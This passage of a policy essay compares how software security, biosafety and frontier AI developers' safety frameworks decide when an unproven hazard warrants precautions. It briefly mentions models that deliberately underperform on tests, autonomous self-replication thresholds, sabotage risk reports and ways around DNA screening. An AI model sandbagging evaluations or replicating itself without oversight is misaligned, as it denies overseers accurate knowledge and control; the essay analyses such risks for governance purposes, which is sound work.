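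Under this order, an agency would have 14 days to fix the 28 Firefox and Thunderbird bugs on an exposed machine. An office laptop that strangers cannot reach from the internet would fall in the second row, and the agency could leave the fix until the next major upgrade, despite the 9.8 rating. The order's definition of exposure fits servers better than browsers, since a browser fetches content from strangers even if they cannot connect to the laptop.

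CISA also left out SSVC's middle grade, which covers flaws with a public proof of concept. A proof of concept therefore doesn't shorten a deadline by itself, though it may be evidence that attackers can automate the attack. A flaw with public exploit code on an exposed machine could still have a 60-day deadline if the attack were hard to automate and gave only partial control. That could prove too long if AI makes it routine to turn a proof of concept into a reliable attack.

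Mozilla kept the same standard of proof as the number of bugs grew. Its April and June advisories use the same sentence about presumed exploitability. More than 100 people contributed code to fix the bugs. AI could eventually make exploits easy enough to write that Mozilla could test every bug. A successful exploit would help Mozilla decide what to fix first, but a failed attempt would still not show that a bug was harmless.

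### How far the comparison applies to AI

A software patch usually takes work only once, and most users lose nothing when a flaw disappears. But a capability rating can lead to restrictions that burden harmless users for as long as they stay in place. If an AI developer applied Mozilla's presumption to every precursor, its false positives would therefore be much more burdensome than Mozilla's.

Some AI safeguards, such as better protection against theft of a model's weights or a narrow filter on weapons questions, resemble patches, and the same presumption suits them. Blocking most biology questions is more like taking a public service offline, which a security team would do only for a flaw that was very dangerous or already being exploited.

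Patching also removes the flaw, while a filter leaves the dangerous ability in the model and makes it harder to reach. The AI developer still has to watch for ways around the filter. Browser makers have a similar problem with defences such as the sandbox, which is one reason they keep fixing bugs that the sandbox should contain.

Proof is easier to obtain in software, where an engineer can run an exploit against a spare computer and learn what it does without harming anyone. An AI evaluator can do much the same for some cyberattacks, but not for biological weapons. Mozilla could often test its presumption that a flaw is exploitable, but chooses not to because the test isn't worth the effort. An evaluator of biological risk is in a weaker position, because nobody can later check even a sample of the presumptions against an actual weapon.

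CISA's catalogue works because the first known attack usually gives a warning while many other systems can still be protected. This holds for many kinds of AI misuse, including fraud and ordinary hacking, but not for an attack that could kill thousands of people or start a pandemic. For those harms, even the most expensive safeguards should not require evidence of a real attack, and the closest demonstration that can be done safely has to be enough.

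Forecasting has the same limit. EPSS's developers can train it on thousands of exploited flaws each month and compare every forecast with what attackers did over the following 30 days. AI developers and governments could collect similar records of attempts to use AI for cybercrime and perhaps forecast which abilities criminals will use next. There is no comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks, so any probability an expert gives for one rests on judgement and proxy tests, and nobody can check it against outcomes as FIRST does with EPSS.

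## How biosafety rates hazards that have not been shown

Biologists often have to choose precautions for a microbe before anyone knows how dangerous it is, and settling the question may require infecting people. Someone rating an AI model is in a position more like theirs than like a software engineer's. US biosafety rules have also changed direction several times since the 1970s, so they show what happens when regulators presume a danger and later have to decide whether to keep presuming it.

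### Assigning a containment level

Laboratories handle microbes at one of four biosafety levels, which set the requirements for the building, equipment and working methods. Biosafety level 1 (BSL-1) is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill. BSL-4 is for agents such as Marburg virus that can kill, may spread through the air and have no available vaccine or treatment. Two federal health agencies, the CDC and NIH, define the US levels in *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2009), a manual they first published in 1984.

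If a barely studied agent is closely related to one that needs BSL-4, the manual requires laboratories to handle it at BSL-4 until they have enough data to confirm or change the level. Florida State University's safety guide, *BSL-4*, describes this relationship as a "close or identical antigenic relationship", which roughly means that the immune system recognises the two agents as alike. The rule therefore uses molecular similarity as a proxy for the risk of human disease.

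Resemblance to a known dangerous agent is enough to raise an agent's biosafety level, which can then be lowered only with data about the agent itself. This presumption covers only agents with dangerous relatives. Most microbes in a handful of soil are undescribed, and requiring BSL-4 for every unknown microbe would stop most microbiology. The presumption can therefore miss a dangerous agent that has no dangerous relatives.

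For other agents, laboratories have to assess the risk of the work they plan. The manual's current edition recommends precautions for many pathogens in its *Agent Summary Statements*, but "only as the starting point" for a laboratory's own assessment. In early 2020, for example, US guidance had laboratories grow the new coronavirus at BSL-3 but allowed routine diagnostic tests at BSL-2. Growing the virus produces far more of it than a patient's swab contains.

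### Recombinant DNA, from a pause to routine work

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He cancelled the experiment after a colleague telephoned to object, a call described in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). According to TIME's *Doomsday*, the worry was that *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, might carry the virus's genes into people and cause cancer years later. SV40 had already contaminated some batches of polio vaccine, so human exposure was a real possibility.

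In July 1974 Paul Berg and other scientists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, though they conceded they had no evidence of any hazard. About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed on conditions for resuming the experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued strict rules for the research it funded, which banned some experiments and assigned the rest to levels of physical containment, often combined with weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

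NIH scientists then deliberately built something close to the feared organism. They put the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Any real danger should have been easiest to see in this test. Working under maximum containment, they fed the bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. Bacteria carrying the viral DNA in a plasmid did not infect the mice.

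A negative result like this means little unless the test could have come out positive. For comparison, Israel, Chan and colleagues gave animals the viral DNA without any bacteria in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (1979). Injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at starting an infection, but a typical infective dose was still a thousandth of a microgram or less. Mice that ate microgram quantities, about a thousand times as much or more, did not become infected. The injection test was therefore very sensitive, and the gut was a poor route for the DNA even when it was not inside bacteria. AI evaluators seldom have a comparison like this because, as Kaur found, almost no developer reports a result from a model known to have the capability.

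Some preparations of a bacterial virus carrying two joined copies of the polyoma DNA did infect mice when injected, and critics complained that supporters of the research had passed over this. The experiments used a tumour virus, so they also could not show what would happen if someone gave a bacterium a toxin gene. Evidence that this danger was real came from experiments in the early 1970s, which Godbold, Ternus and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Case for Limiting ‘Sequences of Concern’*. Adding a particular plasmid to a harmless strain of *E. coli* made it cause disease in pigs.

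NIH substantially revised its rules in December 1978 and then adjusted them about every three months. By then, scientists had also completed more than 250 investigations with recombinant DNA. Even if none had caused illness, that record alone could not rule out harm in up to about 1.2% of investigations, at 95% confidence, and the work was done under containment. The worst-case experiments provided evidence that this record could not, because they tested the conditions most likely to reveal the hazard.

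Much of the original caution proved unnecessary, and it delayed research and caused political conflict. Fredrickson describes about five years of hearings, town meetings, draft laws and attempts to stop the work in court. The pause was still a reasonable bet, because it was short and the people who imposed it wanted to find out whether they were right. Without experiments that could prove the presumption wrong, the 1976 rules might have lasted far longer. NIH is now reconsidering what remains of them. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes a replacement that would cover all biohazards and reduce the requirements for low-risk work.

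### Treating every blood sample as infected

Since the 1980s, hospitals have followed universal precautions, under which staff handle every patient's blood as if it carried HIV or hepatitis B, wearing gloves and taking care with needles. They do this because they can't tell who is infected by looking, and a laboratory test can miss a recent infection.

The cut-off formula shows why testing first makes no sense here. Suppose the precautions cost $1 a sample and would prevent $5,000 of expected harm if the sample were infected (both figures are invented). They are worth taking whenever the chance of infection is above 1 in 5,000, so if 1 sample in 500 is infected, staff should take them every time. Even a perfect test could save only the $1 spent on precautions for a clean sample, so a $20 test would not be worth buying for this purpose.

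The same reasoning supports a narrow filter on weapons questions, but not expensive precautions. If hospitals had to isolate every patient until a test came back, they would want a fast test.

### Judging research by its expected result

Some experiments could make a pathogen more dangerous than it is in nature. Regulators cannot wait for a demonstration, since a successful experiment would create the pathogen they are worried about. US policy therefore based oversight on what experts expected. The 2024 policy on research involving "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" required extra oversight if a dangerous result could be "reasonably anticipated".

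In May 2025 an executive order introduced the category "dangerous gain-of-function research". The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* describes it as work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible and that could have significant consequences for society. Agencies had to suspend such work while the White House wrote a new policy.

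*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaced the 2024 policy. It names seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the revival of an extinct agent. How a project is handled depends on how likely it is to produce one of these outcomes, provided the outcome could also seriously harm society.

| Likelihood of a listed outcome | Federal funding |
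|---|---|
| The research seeks or achieves it, or has a "substantial risk" of doing so | Prohibited |
| Experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood" | Only after an independent body recommends it as falling outside the prohibited category |
| Technically possible but highly unlikely | Allowed without that review |

These rows correspond roughly to the verdicts "shown", "not ruled out" and "ruled out", except that a substantial risk is enough to count as shown. The middle row has a definite consequence, which many AI policies lack. Researchers make the first judgement and must attest to it in writing. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of the attestations that a project is harmless, and an institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years over a false one.

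The policy gives no numbers for "substantial" or "non-trivial". An expert who reads "non-trivial" as 1% will send far more projects to review than one who reads it as 10%, and both readings are defensible. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will cause confusion. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, expects that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

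A researcher who wrongly reports a harmless project faces a review that should take about 90 days, while one who wrongly clears a dangerous project may lose years of funding. This gives researchers a clear incentive to over-report, and many will do so or choose another subject. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins, argues in the same article that the policy is meant to chill all research on infectious disease, though her view of the motive is hard to check.

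虎嗅网 reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The suspension lasts until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review body. If they meet their final deadline, in January 2027, the projects will have waited about a year and a half. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that the restrictions could also leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

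The new policy does fix one weakness of its predecessors. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the earlier rules depended on a limited list of pathogens, while the new one considers the possible consequences of the work. A list is easy to apply but misses anything that was not foreseen when it was written. A rule about consequences can cover a microbe nobody has described yet, and for the same reason it also applies to laboratories whose work nobody had thought dangerous.

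### Screening DNA orders by resemblance

Companies make DNA to order, and a customer could in principle order part of a dangerous pathogen. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces efforts to prevent this to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. In this case the precautions followed a demonstration, and they were voluntary at first.

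Screening software compares each order for synthetic DNA or RNA with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 federal framework called for suppliers to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code). Suppliers could exempt a sequence that matched a pathogen but posed no known risk.

Such exemptions matter because most of a bacterium's genes have nothing to do with disease. They build cell walls or digest sugar, much as they do in harmless species. Godbold and colleagues counted the sequences known to help microbes harm their hosts. For bacteria, they searched thousands of complete genomes and averaged the counts for each species.

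| Organism | Genes | Known harmful sequences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bacillus anthracis* (anthrax) | 5,689 | 19 | 0.34% |
| *Bacillus cereus*, a relative that causes food poisoning | 5,844 | 17 | 0.29% |
| *Yersinia pestis* (plague) | 4,342 | 17 | 0.39% |
| *Yersinia pseudotuberculosis*, a relative that causes a milder illness | 4,329 | 13 | 0.31% |
| SARS-CoV-2 | 27 proteins | 24 | 89% |

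If customers ordered anthrax genes at random and a supplier flagged every one because of its origin, only about 3 flags in 1,000 would involve a sequence known to be harmful. In practice, researchers probably order the harmful genes more often than the rest, but most flags would still be false alarms. Screening by origin also misses hazards, because the milder relatives of notorious species carry almost as many harmful sequences. It works much better for viruses, because nearly the whole genome serves to exploit the host.

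In a paper later published as *Innocent Until Proven Guilty*, Godbold and colleagues conclude that suppliers should flag a non-viral sequence only if published experiments have shown that it or its closest match does harm. They would prefer evidence that adding the sequence makes a microbe dangerous, because if removing it makes a microbe weaker, that shows only that the sequence was necessary. They argue that a supplier has no basis for refusing an order when nobody knows what the sequence does. Their group includes employees of DNA and screening companies, which pay for false alarms, but also Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT who wants tighter controls.

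Their own example of *Legionella*, the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, shows what this standard would miss. About 300 of its genes help it manipulate its host, and scientists know what fewer than half of them do. The standard would therefore treat more than 150 genes as harmless only because their functions are not yet known. It is still sensible for deciding which orders to refuse, since a supplier that refused every gene of unknown function would refuse a large share of all genes, but it is too weak to establish that a sequence is safe.

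The National Academies' *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) found that regulators could not accurately predict danger from a sequence, and suggested a "yellow flag" to mark sequences that deserve attention without restricting them. This flag is close to an alert level for an AI model.

Resemblance to known sequences will probably become a less reliable guide to hazard. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion article in The Scientist, points out that AI can redesign a sequence so that it keeps a dangerous function but resembles known sequences less. A rule that requires published proof of danger for each sequence, or a close match to a sequence with such proof, would be slow to catch these redesigns.

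On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the 2024 framework. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening systems. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* adds that NIST will maintain the list of worrying sequences and test the screening by trying to get past it, and that flagged orders will go straight to authorities such as the FBI. The quality of the list therefore matters more than before, because each false alarm may involve the police as well as a supplier's staff.

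The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover privately funded buyers. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese science-news report, that Esvelt considers the 50-nucleotide minimum a gap that attackers could exploit. In the same report, Gronvall notes that people can alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. In the terms used for AI, screening guards a step that is not strictly necessary. It can still be worthwhile if the other routes are harder, but a clean screening record can't rule out the harm.

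### Which of these features AI ratings have

A higher biosafety level usually lets the work continue. A scientist at BSL-4 can still do the experiment, slowly and at great expense, while the facility's containment protects everyone else. AI developers can contain a model in a similar way while they keep it in-house and its weights are well secured. Once they release it, outsiders use it, and a filter protects the public by blocking the work. Giving vetted laboratories access is the nearest equivalent to a higher containment level, and a cautious rating is much easier to justify if those laboratories can continue their work than if everyone is blocked.

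Biosafety has more outside oversight than AI, though less than people often assume. CDC and NIH describe their manual as advisory but say that laws sometimes make it compulsory. LIMSWiki's *Biosafety level* notes that a directive sets the levels in the European Union. Separate US regulations govern the most dangerous agents. Under the July 2026 policy, researchers rate their own projects first, much as AI developers rate their own models, but an independent body can overrule them, a power AISI lacks. The random audit of harmless verdicts would be worth copying because it checks for false negatives where staged testing misses them.

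Biosafety's process for lowering a rating is the hardest part to apply to AI. AI developers do relax individual safeguards, as Anthropic did when it retrained its biology classifier, but a rule for withdrawing the rating itself would need evidence that stays valid. Microbiologists had such evidence because they kept using the same standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, which they had grown since the 1920s. The 1979 polyoma experiment therefore still applied to the bacteria in use a decade later. AI developers replace their models too quickly for that, so an AI equivalent of the polyoma experiment would be more useful if it tested a proxy across several models than if it tried to justify lowering one model's rating.

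## Writing the standard of proof into a safety framework

A biosafety manual sets out the evidence needed to raise or lower a microbe's biosafety level. AI developers have to write such rules themselves in their safety frameworks, and small differences in wording can change how a capability is rated.

Suppose one developer adds safeguards only after proving that a model has crossed a threshold, while another adds them unless it has proved that the model has not. If proof means 95% confidence, a figure chosen for illustration, the two would disagree about any model whose chance of being dangerous is between 5% and 95%. The model in the worked example had a 21% chance after a positive proxy result, so the first developer would release it without safeguards and the second would add them.

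Neither rule matches the cut-off formula. Requiring proof of safety comes much closer to the 17% cut-off in that example, but it is slightly too lax where a missed danger is bad enough to put the cut-off at 2%.

### Fixed tests with a buffer

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, relied on tests specified in advance. Anthropic wanted the tests to give warning well before a model became dangerous, so it added a sixfold safety buffer, measured in effective compute. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so tripling both raises it ninefold.

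The buffer had to be larger than the gap between tests. Anthropic tested after every fourfold increase, so a model just below the warning level could grow fourfold before its next test. The real threshold was supposed to be at least sixfold above the warning level, which left a margin of at least 1.5 times (6 / 4). In the first version of its framework, in 2024, Google aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning, so it needed a buffer larger than sixfold.

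A buffer of this kind gives less warning when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a sixfold increase takes about ten months, and the 1.5-fold margin lasts about two months. If progress runs twice as fast, compute grows 81-fold a year and both periods halve.

In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish a sixfold buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its methods. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic judged the resulting risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly as models grew.

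### Making the developer prove that a model is below the threshold

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the fixed tests and the buffer with a requirement for an affirmative case, an argument that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic said it made the change because tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or be too conservative compared with the threshold that mattered. Its best tests were also changing too often for its board to approve them beforehand.

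If Anthropic could not show that a model was below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. An inconclusive test therefore counted against release without safeguards, which is why Claude Opus 4 received its provisional rating. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's explanation that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" (ASL-3 was Anthropic's name for the stricter safeguards) and asks whether the tests supported the decision. Under this standard, the tests only had to leave open the possibility of danger, which poor tests do as readily as good ones.

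OpenAI has adopted the same default in practice. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, acknowledges that some tests can help rule out a capability even though passing them does not establish it. The company reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. But it describes having done this "out of an abundance of caution", which is weaker than a promise to do it every time.

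### Leaving the finding to judgement

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 separates indicators from findings. It has two capability levels, "High" for a model that significantly increases existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for one that could open a route with no precedent. Automated tests serve as proxies, and each has an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached a level. OpenAI can follow these tests with "deep dives", such as laboratory studies, expert red-teaming or outside evaluations.

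The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, then interprets the results. According to OpenAI, the group can find that a model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. If no score reaches its indicative threshold, the group may end its review. A score that reaches the indicative threshold does not by itself determine the finding, because the group considers all the evidence, including the quality of the tests. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on the group's recommendations, with oversight from a board committee.

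Under this arrangement, an inquiry can end after a low score, while a high score leads to further investigation. Stopping after a low score is sensible if the tests rarely miss a dangerous model. For models that deliberately underperform, OpenAI also plans either to find ways to draw out their real ability or to use a cautious upper estimate of it. But the policy's section on deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold sets no default for how to treat the model during a deep dive.

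Anthropic moved further towards judgement when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. In the July version, 3.4, Anthropic recommends that a developer whose model reaches a threshold make a "strong argument" about the remaining risk. For known biological and chemical weapons, for example, the argument should show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. The developer no longer has to argue that its model is weak, because it can concede that the model is capable and argue that the safeguards are good.

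The burden of proof still falls on the developer, but Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry and does not bind itself to it unconditionally. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic promises to delay its own work in only two situations, both involving models that can largely automate AI research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, in which case Anthropic must at least match their protection.

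Anthropic requires itself to produce a risk report every three to six months. The report must discuss whether Anthropic's models have crossed the thresholds, how much risk remains and why the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the decision. If their case depends heavily on competitors' models being as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve.

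Nobody has defined what counts as a strong argument. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and thinks outside bodies should eventually judge. For now, it must have a report reviewed externally only if the report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and the report leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI says a full safety case, like those used in aviation, is a goal it has not yet reached.

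### Alerts, tracked levels and yellow lines

Google defines its "critical capability levels" as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by the main foreseeable routes. When a model reaches an alert threshold set below one of these levels, Google prepares a response plan. A model that reaches no level counts as an acceptable risk, so the burden of proof at that stage falls on whoever thinks it is dangerous.

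*Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, covers Google's statement that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro had done the same. An alert that goes off for one model after another is useful only if each alert leads to new work. If Google raises the threshold instead, the alert becomes informative again but gives less warning.

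In April 2026 Google added "tracked capability levels" for less extreme harm. Flynn, King and Dragan explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025, updated April 2026) that the new levels should help Google spot such risks sooner. Google assesses the remaining risk at these levels but requires a full safety case only at the critical levels. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate assessments against the two kinds of level for both weapons and loss of control.

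The critique *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that the tracked and critical levels for weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which Google does not explain. It also finds one tracked level notably vague. A model reaches that level if its abilities mean that human control "cannot be ruled out as being significantly undermined". This wording puts the burden of proof on Google, which must rule out significant undermining to keep a model below the level. Without a named test, though, the phrase could cover every capable model or almost none.

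The Shanghai AI Laboratory uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for intolerable risk. When it tested leading models in July 2025, it reported that none had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed a yellow line in biology and chemistry. Having two lines allows a separate response to risks that have not been ruled out. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, while crossing a red line means suspending development or release.

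### Danger compared with what

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 set a much harder standard for its top category. A model was a critical risk if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not mitigate that risk, in which case Meta would stop developing it. A model that gave significant help without enabling the whole scenario was a high risk, and Meta would not release it until safeguards reduced the risk. Meta replaced this framework in 2026 with its Advanced AI Scaling Framework.

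To prove that a model uniquely enables a harm, an evaluator has to show that the whole chain works with it and that the chain would fail with anything else. The second part gets harder to prove as other companies release similar models. If three developers each had an equally dangerous model, none would uniquely enable the harm, even though someone could use any of them to cause it.

OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. A fixed baseline keeps the threshold from moving, but over time it becomes less useful for measuring how much a new release adds to the danger, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether its own safeguards would help.

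OpenAI handles competitors' releases separately from its capability thresholds. If another company releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but it must first rigorously confirm the facts and find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's. This is better than building competitors' releases into the threshold, because the rating still reflects how dangerous the model is even when the safeguards change.

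### The rules side by side

| Company and version | Trigger | Evidence required | Default under doubt | Rule for lowering a rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | No convincing case that the model is far enough below the threshold | An affirmative case based on tests and forecasts | Act as though the model has crossed | Provisional safeguards could end if later tests cleared the model |
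| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic judges that a model has crossed | A risk report; a "strong argument" is the recommended standard | No general default; the chief executive and scaling officer decide | None stated; protections against known weapons must stay at least as strong |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group finds that a model has reached High or Critical | Automated tests, deep dives where needed, overall judgement | None in the rule; in practice, OpenAI has treated such models as over | None in the rule; safeguards may be relaxed if a competitor's are weaker |
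| Google, April 2026 | Model reaches a tracked or critical level; an alert starts a review | Early warning tests and expert assessment | Response plan after an alert | Alert threshold can rise if the model is still far from the critical level |
| Meta, February 2025 (since replaced) | Model uniquely enables a catastrophic scenario | Threat modelling, tests and expert judgement | Reviewers' judgement | Risk rating falls if safeguards work |

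Only Anthropic's 2024 rule automatically required safeguards after a verdict of "not ruled out", and Anthropic has since dropped it. The last column has the least detail. These developers have thought much harder about how to raise a rating than about how to lower one.

### What the law adds

GovAI notes that voluntary frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Those laws contain the same uncertainty as the frameworks.

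The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most specific about how to account for uncertainty. Developers that sign it must define measurable risk tiers and add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements to the model after testing, weak elicitation and people getting around the safeguards. The code doesn't specify the size of the margin, so a developer could comply with a sixfold buffer or with a paragraph of reasoning. It also requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, so a company whose model reaches its top tier must add another. OpenAI would have to do this for cyber, now that it has found that Astra meets the Critical threshold.

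California's law requires large developers to publish a framework, describe their thresholds in it and follow it. The law sets no standard of proof and requires no margin, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the California model closely. As first passed, it would have banned releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, which would have let courts decide how much doubt was acceptable. Later amendments removed the ban.

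The legal definitions of catastrophe seem to have had little effect on the thresholds. OpenAI's legal framework uses the $1 billion figure for damage, less than a hundredth of what its Preparedness Framework counts as severe. Yet the legal framework's top cyber tier matches the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold almost word for word, and their descriptions of help to novices with known weapons also match. If OpenAI had derived its thresholds from the size of the harm, they should differ between the two frameworks.

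### Whether frameworks promise more confidence than tests can give

The sixfold buffer is the clearest case of false precision, since Anthropic published a number it had no way of measuring. OpenAI's policy has a similar problem. OpenAI says it invests in tests with "high precision and high recall", but developers almost never report the kind of result that, as Kaur pointed out, is needed to measure recall.

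The safeguards raise the same question. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, praises the clearer structure but criticizes OpenAI for not stating how sure it must be that its safeguards work, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The framework requires OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but a developer could call almost any reduction sufficient.

The developers concede much of this. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that the science of testing was too immature for confident predictions about buffers. By February 2026, it found that ruling out its threshold for AI research required more subjective assessments than it liked. It had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for each clearly more capable model, so that less would depend on that judgment. Google admits that its assessments often involve subjective analysis, and OpenAI treats its test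 results as lower bounds on capability.

These replies address the charge of overconfidence by making the rules vaguer. A sixfold buffer was too precise, but outsiders could tell if Anthropic failed to establish it. They would find it much harder to show that an argument was not strong. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers a better remedy, which is to publish a test's limits along with its score. A developer could keep a numerical trigger, state how uncertain it is, and report each time whether the estimate held, so that it could correct the number with experience.

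### Whether thresholds move as models approach them

Anthropic updated its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, and six of those updates changed a capability threshold or its definition. Some of the changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in 2024 and one for help to state weapons programmes in March 2025. It redefined the threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 and has repeatedly revised the one for AI research.

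Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, which it called autonomous replication and adaptation. In 2024 Anthropic loosened this requirement by demoting the threshold to a "checkpoint". Reaching a checkpoint leads to more testing and faster preparation but does not automatically bring in the safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the threshold partly as a placeholder while it worked out what the threats were, and had since concluded that the ability, at the level described, did not justify the stronger safeguards.

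That is a respectable reason, because it concerns the harm. A precursor that turns out to be a poor sign of danger should stop triggering safeguards, just as microbiologists should lower the containment level of a microbe that turns out to be harmless. A critic can fairly reply that the original text never described the threshold as being as temporary as its demotion implied, and that readers had taken it for a commitment.

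The timing of another change looks worse. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its stricter safeguards to no longer require protecting model weights from sophisticated insiders, and later that month it applied those safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the main danger from weapons came from many people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one by breaking its safeguards than through theft by one of a few employees. The argument may be right, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

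OpenAI faced the problem on a larger scale. Its 2025 policy set no safeguards for the Critical level and required the company to halt further development until it had specified some. OpenAI expected to update the policy before any model reached that level, but the 2025 text was still in force when Astra approached it in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting a document that mostly dated from 2023.

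OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company needed a broader approach than its existing framework. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and set up monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Work on Astra continued where it met the new security requirements. Whether this satisfied the order to halt depends on whether requirements written that month count as the missing standard.

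Nothing in this record shows that OpenAI lowered the Critical threshold to avoid it. The weakness was that OpenAI had defined a trigger without specifying a response, so it had to design the response when delay mattered most. A developer that doesn't specify in advance how it will respond at its highest level will probably have to do so under pressure.

Despite this criticism, developers should be able to revise thresholds, because models change and a threshold based on a bad proxy will keep producing false alarms until someone corrects it. A simple rule would let them do this without changing the result for a model already under test. The developer would judge that model by the old text, publish what the new text would have implied, and apply the new text from the next model onwards. If a serious error in the old text made this unreasonable, someone outside the team releasing the model should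 have to approve the exception.

### Whether provisional ratings become permanent

When Anthropic gave Opus 4 its provisional rating, it applied the safeguards as a precaution because it was unsure about the model, and it left open removing them if further tests cleared it. By July 2026 those safeguards had become a minimum standard, as Anthropic's policy committed it to "maintain or improve on" them for known weapons and to keep them equally or more robust over time.

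Anthropic can fairly reply that its models improved. Later ones such as Fable 5 gave significant help in Anthropic's own assessments, so a minimum that began as a guess now has evidence behind it. Anthropic has also made the safeguards less burdensome by retraining its classifier. Precautions can be worth keeping permanently even when the doubt remains, as universal precautions in hospitals are, because the burden is so small.

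But what is true of later models may not have been true of Opus 4, and the next provisional rating may involve a more expensive safeguard. A developer has little reason to finish a study once the safeguards are in place and the model is selling. Removing the safeguards would bring criticism, while keeping them mostly harms users who may never learn that the evidence was thin. This alone will tend to make provisional ratings last, even if nobody intends it.

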